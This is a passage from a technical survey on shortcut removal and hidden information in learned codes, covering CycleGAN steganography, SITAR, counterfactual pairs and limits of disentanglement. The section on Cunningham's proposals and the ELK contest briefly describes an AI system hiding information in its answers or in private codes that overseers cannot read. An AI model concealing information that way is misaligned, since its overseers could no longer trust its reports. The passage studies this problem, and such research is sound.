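- **Edited photographs.** Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees.

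They also found that adding a faint pattern to almost any map could make $G$ produce any photograph they chose. The pattern needed became fainter during training, which suggests that $G$ was becoming more sensitive to such signals while $F$ learned to produce them.

A photograph contains more information than a map, so the cycle loss penalizes the model for losing details that a map without hidden signals can't include. This may explain some of the hidden information, but it can't explain all of it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found similar signals when translating between two computer-rendered actors, where each image has exactly one correct translation.

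### Defences against hidden signals

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two defences. One adds noise to the translated image before reconstruction. The other adds a discriminator that receives the original and the reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the reconstruction. To measure the hidden signal, they translated video-game street scenes into maps that mark each kind of object with a fixed colour. They then changed every pixel to the nearest of these fixed colours and measured how much the reconstruction error rose.

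The rise was 27.4 for ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the extra discriminator, so both defences reduced the signal without eliminating it. With the extra discriminator, the maps still held hidden information about road markings. Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weights on the cycle loss in both defended versions, which may explain some of the improvement. On aerial photographs, where they kept the weights the same, noise reduced the rise from 21.8 to 12.3.

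Noise is a weaker defence against a shortcut than against a hidden photograph, because a shortcut may need only one bit. Suppose an encoder adds a fixed pattern of ±1 brightness level to the 784 pixels of a red digit and subtracts it from a green one. Suppose each pixel then receives noise with a standard deviation of about 8 levels, as in the street-scene experiment. Multiplying each noisy pixel by the pattern and adding up the results gives a sum that averages +784 for red digits and −784 for green ones, with a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{784} = 224$. These averages are 3.5 standard deviations from zero, which is enough to identify the colour more than 99.9% of the time if the digit doesn't resemble the pattern.

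Other researchers have blurred or compressed the translated image, or dropped the half of the cycle that has to recover the missing details. Another approach is to store those details separately. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, and *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed a similar idea for cases such as maps whose place names have no counterpart in photographs.

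When StegoGAN translates a map into a photograph, a mask separates out the map features that have no counterpart in photographs, and the photograph is generated from the rest. The network that restores the map receives the separated features directly, along with a slightly noisy copy of the photograph. A penalty keeps the mask small, since otherwise all the information could bypass the photograph.

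StegoGAN's approach is much like giving the shortcut its own part of the code. In a test on brain scans, CycleGAN added false tumours to 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN. This score measures invented details in the output, so a low score doesn't prove that the intermediate image has no hidden signal.

### Private signals between an encoder and a decoder

An encoder and decoder can develop a private signal whenever the code has room for information it is not supposed to carry and including that information lowers the loss. Training the two networks together makes this easier because each can adapt to the other, and the signal does not need to mean anything outside that pair.

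The same problem affects recent autoencoders whose code is ordinary text. One network describes a language model's internal activations in words, and another reconstructs the activations from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rewards the first network for descriptions that let the second reconstruct the activations accurately, and trains the second on those descriptions. This reward does not require the words to have their usual meaning.

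*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls wording that works only for the trained pair of networks a "co-adapted private code". Its test replaces the second network with an independently trained one and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. A probe can learn to read a private signal, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would understand it.

### Leakage from encoder networks

Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, traced much of the leakage to the encoder itself. Their code has a class part, such as the model of a car, and a content part, such as the viewpoint. Instead of computing these with an encoder, they treat the codes as free variables and adjust them during training along with the decoder. All images of a class share one class code $e_y$, and each image $x_i$ has its own content code $c_i$. The loss is

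$$\sum_i \lVert D(e_{y_i}, c_i + \varepsilon_i) - x_i\rVert + \lambda\lVert c_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise of fixed size. The distance between images compares features from a pretrained network.

The shared class code can't contain the viewpoint of any particular image. The content code could contain the car model, but the noise and the penalty on the code's size discourage storing unnecessary information there. The next table shows how often a classifier identified the car model from the content code. Random guessing would be correct less than 1% of the time.

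| Class code | Content code | Limit on content code | Car model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an encoder | From an encoder | Fixed noise and size penalty | 92% |
| Optimised directly | From an encoder | KL penalty | 93% |
| Optimised directly | From an encoder | Fixed noise and size penalty | 22% |
| Optimised directly | Optimised directly | None | 10% |
| Optimised directly | Optimised directly | Fixed noise and size penalty | under 1% |

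Gabbay and Hoshen attribute the difference to initialisation. An encoder computes its codes from the image, so even before training they contain information about the car model, which training must then remove. A directly optimised code starts as random numbers, with no information about the car. The version with a content encoder and fixed noise reached a slightly lower training loss than the fully optimised version (13.34 against 13.94) but leaked far more of this information. The loss therefore did not favour the cleaner code, and the amount of leakage depended on the course of training.

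The KL penalty failed on another dataset, where 126 of the 128 content coordinates became pure noise but the other two had large means and very little noise. Those two could still carry a lot of information. Fixed noise prevents this because the network can't reduce it for particular coordinates.

New images have no optimised codes, so a second stage trains encoders to reproduce the finished codes. The figures for the fully optimised versions come from these encoders, which shows that an encoder doesn't have to leak unwanted information if the codes it is trained on contain none.

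The method also did better than the cycle-consistent VAE, whose content code revealed the car model 8% of the time and whose class code revealed the viewpoint 80% of the time. But the method needs a class label for every training image, which for shortcut removal means a shortcut label. The car images show every model from the same viewpoints, so they don't test the case where model and viewpoint are correlated.

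### Cunningham's preferred representations

Hoagy Cunningham's *Distilled Representations Research Agenda* proposes an autoencoder that people could use to understand another network's internal state. Where people know what the state represents, they specify a "preferred representation", and training pushes the code towards it. Cunningham hopes that the need to compress the state will lead the autoencoder to use the same scheme in other cases.

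A small experiment showed that an autoencoder can hide information in its code. The inputs were strings of $2N$ random binary digits, and the code had only $N$ numbers. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and a code equal to the first $N$ digits. The autoencoder stored the second half of the string in small variations around those values. For example, 0.98 and 1.02 could both represent a 1 in the first half, while the difference between them encoded a digit from the second half. Each shift adds only 0.0004 to the squared error in the code, while guessing the second-half digit would add 0.25 to the reconstruction error.

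Cunningham's remedy relies on different autoencoders storing the extra information in different ways:

1. Train several autoencoders separately with the same preferred representation.
2. Freeze their decoders.
3. Train a new encoder, pairing it with a randomly chosen decoder for each batch.

The new encoder can rely only on signals that the decoders interpret the same way. In the experiment, which used eight autoencoders, it soon learned to transmit the first half of the string but transmitted almost nothing useful about the second. The method also worked when fewer than one in 50 examples had a preferred representation. Freezing the decoders matters because networks trained together would eventually develop a shared hidden code, as Cunningham warned in an earlier post, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*.

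Cunningham's *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) then tested the main assumption on photographs of 200 bird species. Concept bottleneck models first predict features such as a spotted wing, then use only those predictions to identify the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit predicting a feature may also encode other information.

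The bird models did this. Training both stages together gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 40% when the feature predictor was trained first and then left unchanged. When Cunningham replaced the predicted features with human labels, the jointly trained model's accuracy fell to about 15% and the separately trained model's to about 30%.

Separately trained models also stored the extra information in very similar ways. When Cunningham passed one model's feature predictions to another model's species classifier, accuracy hardly changed. These models had all started from the same pretrained image network. Models trained from scratch did not share a hidden code, but they were also much less accurate, so the comparison is inconclusive.

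Training the models with different settings made their hidden codes less compatible. But a small network could tell which of two models had produced a set of predictions, with 86% and 98% accuracy for two pairs with different settings, and 82% and 98% for two pairs with the same settings. A classifier trained on both models' predictions could therefore learn to decode each model's code separately. Freezing the classifier did not fully solve the problem either, because a classifier that had never been trained on hidden information still did better with predictions from the jointly trained models.

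Cunningham's method therefore removes private signals that vary between autoencoders, but not signals they share. The autoencoders could easily all share a colour shortcut, especially if they start from the same pretrained network.

The proposal grew out of a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what its internal state represents even when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a further difficulty for this family of proposals. Even if the system can't hide information in the wording of its answers, it could still hide it in its choice of answers to questions people can't check.

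Even without private signals, a code for what is true and a code for what a person would believe may be identical in the cases people understand. The preferred representation then fits both, just as the labels in HappyFaces fit both the expression and the caption.

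## Consistency of the classifier's predictions

Removing every trace of a shortcut from a code is difficult, as CycleGAN's hidden signals show. The alternative is to leave the shortcut in the code and use a consistency loss to train the classifier to ignore it. This protects only that classifier, so a new one trained on the same code without the consistency loss can still learn to use the shortcut.

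### How SITAR works

Pal and colleagues developed SITAR ("shortcut invariance via targeted anisotropic regularization") as an alternative to Chroma-VAE, which they had found to leave a shrunken copy of the shortcut in the code. SITAR needs no shortcut labels. It assumes that a disentangled code stores the shortcut in a few coordinates, and that these correlate with the label more strongly than the others do. A VAE and a classifier $f$ train together, as follows:

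1. Encode a batch of images. Each image gets a mean $\mu$ and a randomly drawn code $z$.
2. For each coordinate $j$, compute $v_j = |\mathrm{corr}(\mu_j, y)|$ over the batch. Treat $v_j$ as a constant, so that training cannot lower it directly.
3. Add noise in proportion to the correlation: $\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha v_j e_j$, where $e_j$ is standard normal.
4. Train the classifier to predict the label from the noisy code, and to give the same output for the noisy and the clean code.

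The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) + \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, f(\bar z))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_e\,\lVert f(z) - f(\bar z)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f$ gives logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. At test time, the classifier receives $\mu$ without noise.

To check the assumption, Pal and colleagues trained a VAE without labels on digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. One coordinate had a correlation of 0.72 with the label, close to the 0.8 that a coordinate recording colour perfectly would have. Changing this coordinate altered the digit's colour but not its shape. The coordinates that altered the shape had small correlations with the label.

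### The penalty for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two coordinates, $f(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$. The noise changes its output by

$$f(\bar z) - f(z) = \alpha\,(v_1 w_1 e_1 + v_2 w_2 e_2).$$

The two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross term disappears when we square this and take the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(\bar z) - f(z)\big)^2 = \alpha^2\,(v_1^2 w_1^2 + v_2^2 w_2^2).$$

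If the correlation is 0.72 for the colour coordinate and 0.1 for a shape coordinate, the penalty is $\alpha^2(0.518\,w_1^2 + 0.01\,w_2^2)$. The same weight is therefore penalised about 52 times as much on colour as on shape. Uniform noise, with every $v_j = 1$, would give $\alpha^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which penalises both coordinates equally. The classifier would still rely more on colour, because colour predicts the training labels better. In the experiments, accuracy on the reversed test was close to that of ordinary training when the noise was uniform.

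For a general classifier, Pal and colleagues expand the loss for small $\alpha$. Let $J_j$ be the vector of derivatives of the logits with respect to $z_j$, and let $g$ and $H$ be the first and second derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. The two classifier terms are then approximately

$$\mathrm{CE}(y, f(z)) + \alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \Big[\, J_j^\top\big(\tfrac12 H + \lambda I\big) J_j + \tfrac12 \sum_c g_c\, \frac{\partial^2 f_c}{\partial z_j^2} \Big].$$

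The first term in the brackets penalises a steep response to coordinate $j$. The part with $\lambda$ comes from the consistency loss and reduces to the formula above when the classifier is linear. The part with $H$ comes from training on noisy codes. The last term depends on how the response curves and can be positive or negative. It is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, whose response is piecewise linear, so Pal and colleagues use GELU, a smooth alternative.

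When Pal and colleagues set $\lambda = 0$ on the digits, which kept the noise but removed the consistency loss, the method did no better than ordinary training. The formula helps explain why. For a two-class classifier with one output, $H = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1. $H$ is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident.

The colour is still detectable after the noise is added. If the colour coordinate is ±1 and $\alpha = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.72 and leaves the coordinate's sign unchanged 92% of the time. The sign then matches the label for about 83% of the training images, compared with 75% for shape. Colour therefore still predicts the label better than shape does, so the classifier has to be penalised for responding to it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 or 0.1 helped a little, and values from 1 to 10 brought accuracy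 close to that of a classifier that uses only shape.

### Results

SITAR scored 70.3% on the reversed digits after training with complete correlation, while ordinary training scored 0%. A classifier that uses only colour gets every reversed digit wrong, so the method made the classifier rely on shape.

Pal and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on photographs 64 pixels wide in which shortcut and label were completely correlated. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

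| Task (shortcut) | Ordinary network | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | 64.2% / 27.5% | 82.0% / 54.4% | 81.1% / 58.9% |
| CelebA, attractive (smiling) | 54.4% / 15.3% | 66.9% / 53.1% | 63.6% / 61.0% |
| Waterbirds | 56.8% / 23.9% | 70.5% / 11.2% | 57.1% / 31.0% |

The gains over ordinary training on CelebA are large. The lead over Chroma-VAE is less certain, because Pal and colleagues probably did not rerun that method. Their CelebA figures for it match those Yang and colleagues published and include no measure of variation between runs.

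The worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 31.0%, is the best in the table but below chance, so the classifier still follows the background. On Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, SITAR scored 83.3% on new hospitals and an ordinary network scored 81.6%. The difference is within the variation between runs.

Pal and colleagues report a much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 87.3%, in a different setting. Their network started from features pretrained on ImageNet and received larger images. They used the standard training set, in which 5% of images conflict with the shortcut, and chose between models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. In the runs from pixels, they chose models without group labels. We therefore can't learn much about SITAR's contribution by comparing the two figures, or conclude from the higher one that SITAR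 can handle complete correlation.

### Does the shortcut correlate most with the label?

Pal and colleagues found that SITAR worked even when the core feature predicted the label better than the shortcut did. In their test, the digits' shape matched the label 75% of the time and their colour matched it only 70% of the time. SITAR would seem to fail in this case because the core feature should receive more noise.

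This test is easier than it looks because, when shape and colour disagree, shape now predicts the label correctly more often. Even an ideal ordinary classifier would therefore rely on shape, so the test mainly shows that SITAR does not suppress the more predictive feature.

One explanation is that shape is spread over many coordinates. Suppose that a feature has a correlation of $r$ with the label and that the code spreads it evenly over $k$ uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. Each coordinate then has a correlation of only $r/\sqrt{k}$. To give the whole feature a weight $W$, a linear classifier puts $W/\sqrt{k}$ on each coordinate, and the total penalty is

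$$\alpha^2 \cdot k \cdot \frac{r^2}{k} \cdot \frac{W^2}{k} = \frac{\alpha^2 r^2 W^2}{k}.$$

In the 70% test, colour has a correlation of 0.4 and shape 0.5. If each occupied a single coordinate, the penalty per unit of squared weight would be $0.16\,\alpha^2$ for colour and $0.25\,\alpha^2$ for shape, and SITAR would favour colour, the shortcut. Spreading shape over two coordinates lowers its penalty to $0.125\,\alpha^2$, below that of colour.

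Real shape codes are probably spread over more coordinates than this. Their coordinates tend to describe properties such as slant and roundness, and whether a digit is 5–9 depends on a complicated combination of them, so no single coordinate would correlate strongly with the label. This could be tested directly by forcing shape into one coordinate and checking whether SITAR suppresses it.

A least-squares example shows how much difference spreading can make when colour matches the label 90% of the time. Colour occupies one coordinate, which has a correlation of 0.72 with the label, and shape is spread over 25 coordinates, which each have a correlation of 0.1. Without a penalty, the best linear classifier gives colour a weight of 0.62 and shape a weight of 0.28. With the penalty at $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, colour's weight falls to 0.16 and shape's rises to 0.42, so the classifier still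 uses colour a little but relies more on shape.

SITAR therefore penalises features that are both predictive and concentrated in a few coordinates. This suits a colour, which one number can describe, much better than a background, because a photograph of water or forest takes many numbers to describe and each may correlate only weakly with the label. The poor result on Waterbirds from pixels fits this explanation. SITAR would also wrongly penalise a core feature that occupied a single coordinate.

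### Could the encoder outgrow the noise?

Multiplying a coordinate by three leaves its correlation with the label unchanged, so the noise stays the same size while the signal triples. A linear classifier can then divide its weight by three and make the same predictions, with one ninth of the penalty. The classifier's losses also train the encoder, which pushes it to enlarge the colour coordinate.

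The KL term of the VAE penalises this enlargement. A coordinate with a mean of $\pm m$ adds $\beta m^2/2$ to the loss. With $\beta = 2$, as in the main digit experiments, increasing $m$ from 1 to 3 raises this penalty from 1 to 9. A classifier that already uses shape can lower its cross-entropy by at most about 0.29 by using colour as well, so the enlargement would increase the total loss. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce the penalty, but $\beta$ also has to be high enough to separate colour from shape.

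SITAR deals well with the faint copies of the shortcut that undermine Chroma-VAE, because correlation does not depend on scale. If a colour coordinate had values of ±0.1 and a correlation of 0.72, SITAR would add noise about seven times as large as the coordinate. A linear classifier would need ten times as much weight to use this coordinate as to use one with values of ±1, and the penalty would be 100 times as large.

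The encoder could also avoid the noise because $v_j$ measures only linear correlation. In the earlier example, the code is ±1 for green digits and ±2 for red ones, with a random sign, so it has no correlation with the label. SITAR would add almost no noise to this code, yet a neural network could recover the colour from it perfectly. The digit results suggest that the encoder did not learn such a code there, but the noise rule does not prevent it.

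### Where to apply the consistency loss

SITAR applies its consistency loss to the classifier's output, while several pair-based methods apply one to the code. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) compared these two placements by applying the same kind of loss at different depths of one network.

The artificial data imitate videos with sound. Each "video" is a vector of 32 numbers that mixes one of eight events with one of eight appearances. The network has to predict the sound, which depends on the event but not the appearance. In training, each event is always paired with its own appearance, which is easier to read from the vector than the event is. In the test, appearances are random. The consistency loss compares the network's responses to a video and to a copy that differs only in appearance.

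| Where the consistency loss applies | Squared error with random appearances |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.184 |
| Layer 1 | 0.083 |
| Layer 2 | 0.098 |
| Layer 3 | 0.0018 |
| Output | 0.0010 |

The error under the training conditions was between 0.0010 and 0.0016 in every case, so it would not have revealed the differences. Consistency at the output removed the shortcut completely by this measure, but consistency in the first two layers removed only about half of the error.

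Rescaling probably explains much of this. As with the faint copies in Chroma-VAE, an early layer can shrink the appearance signal to lower the penalty, and a later layer can magnify it again. The output can't be rescaled this way, because no layer follows it and the sounds it must match fix its scale. A heavier penalty might have helped in the early layers, but they could still have lowered it by shrinking the signal.

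Applying the consistency loss to the classifier's predictions also changed its internal representation. A linear probe of the last hidden layer identified the appearance 24% of the time, compared with 100% after ordinary training and 12.5% by chance, so some of the shortcut remained. The event could still be decoded perfectly.

### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

SITAR has to guess which coordinates hold the shortcut. Xu and colleagues instead change the shortcut itself, which makes each altered example a counterfactual: what the same video would have been with another appearance. A pair of this kind turns the recolouring test for invariance into a training loss,

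$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2,$$

where $x'$ is the counterfactual of $x$. Under complete correlation, this loss supplies the information that the training labels lack, because it is zero for a predictor based on the event but not for one based on appearance.

Having pairs of original and altered examples matters more than the form of the loss. Training on each altered example with the original label gave an error of 0.0012, compared with 0.0011 for the consistency loss. The consistency loss has an advantage when labels are scarce, because it can use unlabelled pairs. With labels for only 2% of the examples, its error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0055 for training on altered examples with the original labels.

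In a test closer to the running example, Xu and colleagues assigned each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour and trained a network to produce a different musical tone for each digit. When the digits were coloured randomly, the ordinary network produced the right tone 16.0% of the time, and the network trained with recoloured pairs 93.0%.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs for only a small share of the training images. Its loss compares the contribution of each feature to each class, $R_{jc} = z_j \theta_{cj}$, where $\theta_{cj}$ is the final layer's weight on feature $j$ for class $c$. Shrinking a feature and enlarging its weight to compensate leaves this product unchanged, so such rescaling does not lower the penalty. Another term keeps the contributions for different labels apart, which prevents a constant solution.

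Each training step first reduces the difference within pairs, then reduces the classification loss. If too many pairs receive two different predictions, the method shortens the second update so that it cannot undo the first.

| Task (shortcut) | How the pairs were made | Ordinary network | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, reversed test (colour) | Recolour the digit | 16.1% | 72.8% |
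| Waterbirds, worst group | Paste the bird onto the other background | 37.9% | 86.3% |
| CelebA, worst group (gender) | Edit the portrait with an image generator | 47.8% | 74.7% |

The digit result almost equals the 73.1% that the same kind of network achieves with greyscale digits. The Waterbirds result is more impressive, because the training set had complete correlation and the method used only 124 pairs. Even with 40 pairs, it reached 83.9%. Comparing 86.3% with SITAR's 31.0% would exaggerate the value of the pairs, because the ordinary network in this comparison started from pretrained features and already did better than SITAR, which started from pixels.

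Accuracy depends on the balance between the two updates. When Surner and colleagues applied the losses without adjusting the size of the second update, accuracy was 10.2% on the digits and 33.1% on Waterbirds, worse than ordinary training. Their method shrinks the second update when the share of disagreeing pairs exceeds a threshold. In one set of digit experiments, raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 33.2%. They tuned these settings on held-out images from the reversed conditions, and people often lack such images in practice.

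### Real and generated pairs

A perfect pair shares everything except the shortcut. Recoloured digits meet this condition, while naturally occurring pairs rarely do. Surner and colleagues compared three ways of pairing digits:

| Pairs | Accuracy on the reversed test |
|---|---|
| The same image in two colours | 72.8% |
| Two images of the same digit, chosen for similar shape | 67.2% |
| Two random images of the same digit | 62.6% |

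Two images of a 7 also differ in handwriting, so the loss discourages the classifier from using details of shape as well as colour. *Model Patching* (2020) found a similar problem on Waterbirds, where applying the consistency loss to unmatched real images from different groups gave a result 14.84% lower than using generated pairs. Strengthening the loss did not help.

Photographing the same object more than once gives better real pairs. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) group images that share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person, and penalise the variance of the predictions within each group. Only a small fraction of the images needs identity labels, and the shortcut need not be specified. But the shortcut must vary within the groups, so repeated X-rays of one patient at one hospital would not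 teach a classifier to ignore the hospital.

Generated pairs avoid this problem, but they need an edit that changes only the shortcut. For portraits, Surner and colleagues asked an image generator to change the person's gender while keeping the hair colour. Some edits changed the hair colour, some failed to change the apparent gender, and others altered the skin tone, accessories or angle of the head. The result was 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between runs. Just Train Twice, which needs no pairs, reached 81.1% on the same task, where the training data do include some blond men.

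An image can also look correctly edited and still contain traces of the original. *Model Patching* generates its pairs with CycleGAN, which can leave such hidden traces in its outputs. If a digit recoloured from red to green kept a faint sign of having been red, a classifier could detect the original red in both images, and its predictions would agree even though it still depended on colour.

Other methods use human knowledge to guide the changes. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses human annotations, such as boxes around the object that determines the label. It alters the area outside the box to create images with the same label, and the area inside to create images that no longer have it. This works for separating a bird from its background, but not a digit's colour from its shape.

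*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) offers a way to look for shortcuts that nobody knows in advance. The method generates counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that show what would change the classifier's answer. A teacher decides which of these changes should matter, and the method uses that feedback to correct the classifier. Adding examples does not guarantee a robust classifier, however. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a review-classification task in which adding counterfactual texts fails to produce one.

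A consistency loss can also make a model less sensitive to changes that should matter. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned MMAudio, a pretrained network that generates sound for videos, so that recolouring a video would affect the sound less. They then measured how often an edit changed the type of sound. For videos converted to greyscale, the rate fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. It also fell from 58.3% to 43.1% for videos played backwards, where the sound may need to change. The rate barely changed for videos with rotated colours.

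Finally, the pairs have to vary every shortcut that is sufficient on its own to identify the event. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, three appearance features each identified the event perfectly in training. The error was 0.160 with no pairs, 0.201 with pairs that varied two of the features, and 0.0001 with pairs that varied all three. Blocking two shortcuts made the network rely more on the third. When each feature instead predicted the event with probability 0.8, varying just one of them cut the error from 0.0040 to 0.0005.

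## Why an unsupervised objective cannot guarantee separation

SITAR works only if a VAE puts colour into a few coordinates of the code, but the VAE's own loss uses no labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee this separation. For any code that stores independent factors separately, infinitely many other codes mix the factors in every coordinate and fit the images equally well.

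### Two codes for the same images

Suppose that two independent factors determine each image: $a$ for shape (such as the slant of a digit) and $b$ for colour (on a scale from green to red). Both have a standard normal distribution. One code stores $a$ and $b$. Another rotates them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance $\tfrac12(1+1) = 1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$. Since they are jointly normal, they are independent, so the pair $(u, v)$ has the same distribution as $(a, b)$. A second decoder can compute $a = (u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (u-v)/\sqrt2$ and output the same image as the first. The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from images alone which one is right, however many we have.

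The rotated code is useless for removing the shortcut, because whichever coordinate the designer deletes, the other still predicts with 75% accuracy whether the digit is on the red or the green side of the scale.

The theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density. The proof converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates the result so that every new coordinate depends on every factor, and converts back to the original distributions. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that the result holds even with infinite data. Separation may still happen in practice, but something other than the data has to favour the right code, such as an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of the model or training method towards some solutions over others.

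VAEs have such a bias because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. Suppose an image determines $a$ to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and $b$ to within 0.5. In the rotated code, the errors in $u$ and $v$ are correlated, which independent noise cannot represent, so the VAE loss is about 1.4 bits per image higher than for the original code. But if the image determines both factors equally precisely, the loss is the same for both codes.

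### What 12,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, most of them synthetic. They used six VAE methods designed for disentanglement, training each at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds for each strength. The seeds set the starting weights and other random choices in training.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good setting.

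Runs that happen to separate the factors are hard to identify without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total VAE loss did not reliably predict the disentanglement score. Settings that scored well on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on another dataset only 59.3% of the time. Someone who trains 50 VAEs on unlabelled X-rays may therefore have one with a well-separated code but no way to identify it.

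With stronger penalties, the sampled codes generally became less correlated across coordinates, but the encoder's means became more correlated. This matters for leakage because the final classifier usually receives the means. The two correlations can differ when a second coordinate holds a faint copy of the shortcut. For example, if one coordinate has a mean of ±1 for colour and another has a mean of ±0.1 with noise of about 1, the sampled values have a correlation of only about 0.1, while the means are perfectly correlated.

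### When shape and colour are correlated

So far the factors have been independent, and the mixed and separate codes have been equally good. When the factors are correlated, a penalty on dependence between coordinates favors the mixed code. If $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.8, $u$ and $v$ are still uncorrelated, and rescaling them gives exactly the independent normal distribution that the VAE uses as its prior. The separate code cannot match this prior, which adds 0.74 bits per image to its loss.

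In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in general that if the factors are correlated and the prior treats the coordinates as independent, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its code is entangled. A disentangled model generates unusual combinations of factors too often because it draws each factor independently.

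In the coloured digits, shape and colour agree 70% of the time, but a model that samples them independently makes them agree only 50% of the time. This lowers its log-likelihood by 0.12 bits per image. A code that stores shape and whether colour agrees with it avoids this loss, because agreement is equally common for both shapes. This code is entangled under Träuble and colleagues' definition, but its shape coordinate is exactly what the final classifier needs. A code that stores colour and agreement gives the same likelihood but has no coordinate for shape alone. A clean shape coordinate is therefore compatible with the proposition, but the likelihood doesn't favour it.

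A penalty of 0.12 bits is small enough for a network's other tendencies to outweigh it, which may be why VAEs often do separate colour from shape in these digits. Träuble and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of 4,260 models. The next table shows their entanglement score for images of simple 3D objects in which they had correlated object size with viewing angle. The score is higher when two factors share coordinates, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation.

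| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| $\sigma = 0.4$ | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| $\sigma = 0.7$ | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the strongly correlated cases, one coordinate typically followed the main line of the correlation and another ran across it, much like $u$ and $v$. The effect was far smaller on two other datasets, where the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

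Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. Standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with correlation strength, partly because they average over all factors. One entangled model also reconstructed combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data, so good reconstructions of rare combinations are not evidence of separation.

### Replacing independence with possibility

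Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, ask for less than independence. They require only that every combination of values be possible, however rare. For each pair of coordinates $i$ and $j$, their penalty is

$$\max_{z \,\in\, Z_i \times Z_j}\; \min_{z' \in\, Z_{ij}} \lVert z - z' \rVert .$$

The penalty combines coordinate $i$ from one image in the batch with coordinate $j$ from any other, and is the largest distance from any such combination to its nearest real pair.

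Adding it to a VAE with an adjustable $\beta$ raised the disentanglement score on the 3D objects from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100 when the factors were independent. The score rose from 37.1 to 47.9 with three correlated pairs of factors, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others. Despite these gains, separation was still far from complete under correlation.

The penalty does not restore the guarantee, and Roth and colleagues say they still rely on the tendencies of autoencoders. If the factors fill a square, the construction in Locatello and colleagues' proof gives a mixed code that fills the same square. In the coloured digits, all four combinations of shape and colour occur, but so do all four combinations of shape and agreement. Under complete correlation with clean labels, the correct code breaks the requirement because there are no green 5–9s or red 0–4s. Rare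 combinations also cause trouble. In the standard Waterbirds training set, about half of all random batches of 64 images would contain no waterbird on land.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also does not assume that the factors are independent. Its method mixes parts of codes according to rules chosen in advance and trains the model to make the resulting images valid. When three pairs of factors were strongly correlated, its score fell from 0.837 to 0.801, which is within the variation between runs. The rules take the place of the independence assumption, so the designer has to know something about how the factors combine.

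### Two results on beta

Raising $\beta$, the weight of the KL term, is the simplest way to push a VAE towards independent coordinates. It seems to harm Chroma-VAE but help SITAR. The table shows the accuracy of Chroma-VAE's second classifier on the coloured digits.

| $\beta$ | Training conditions | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
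| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

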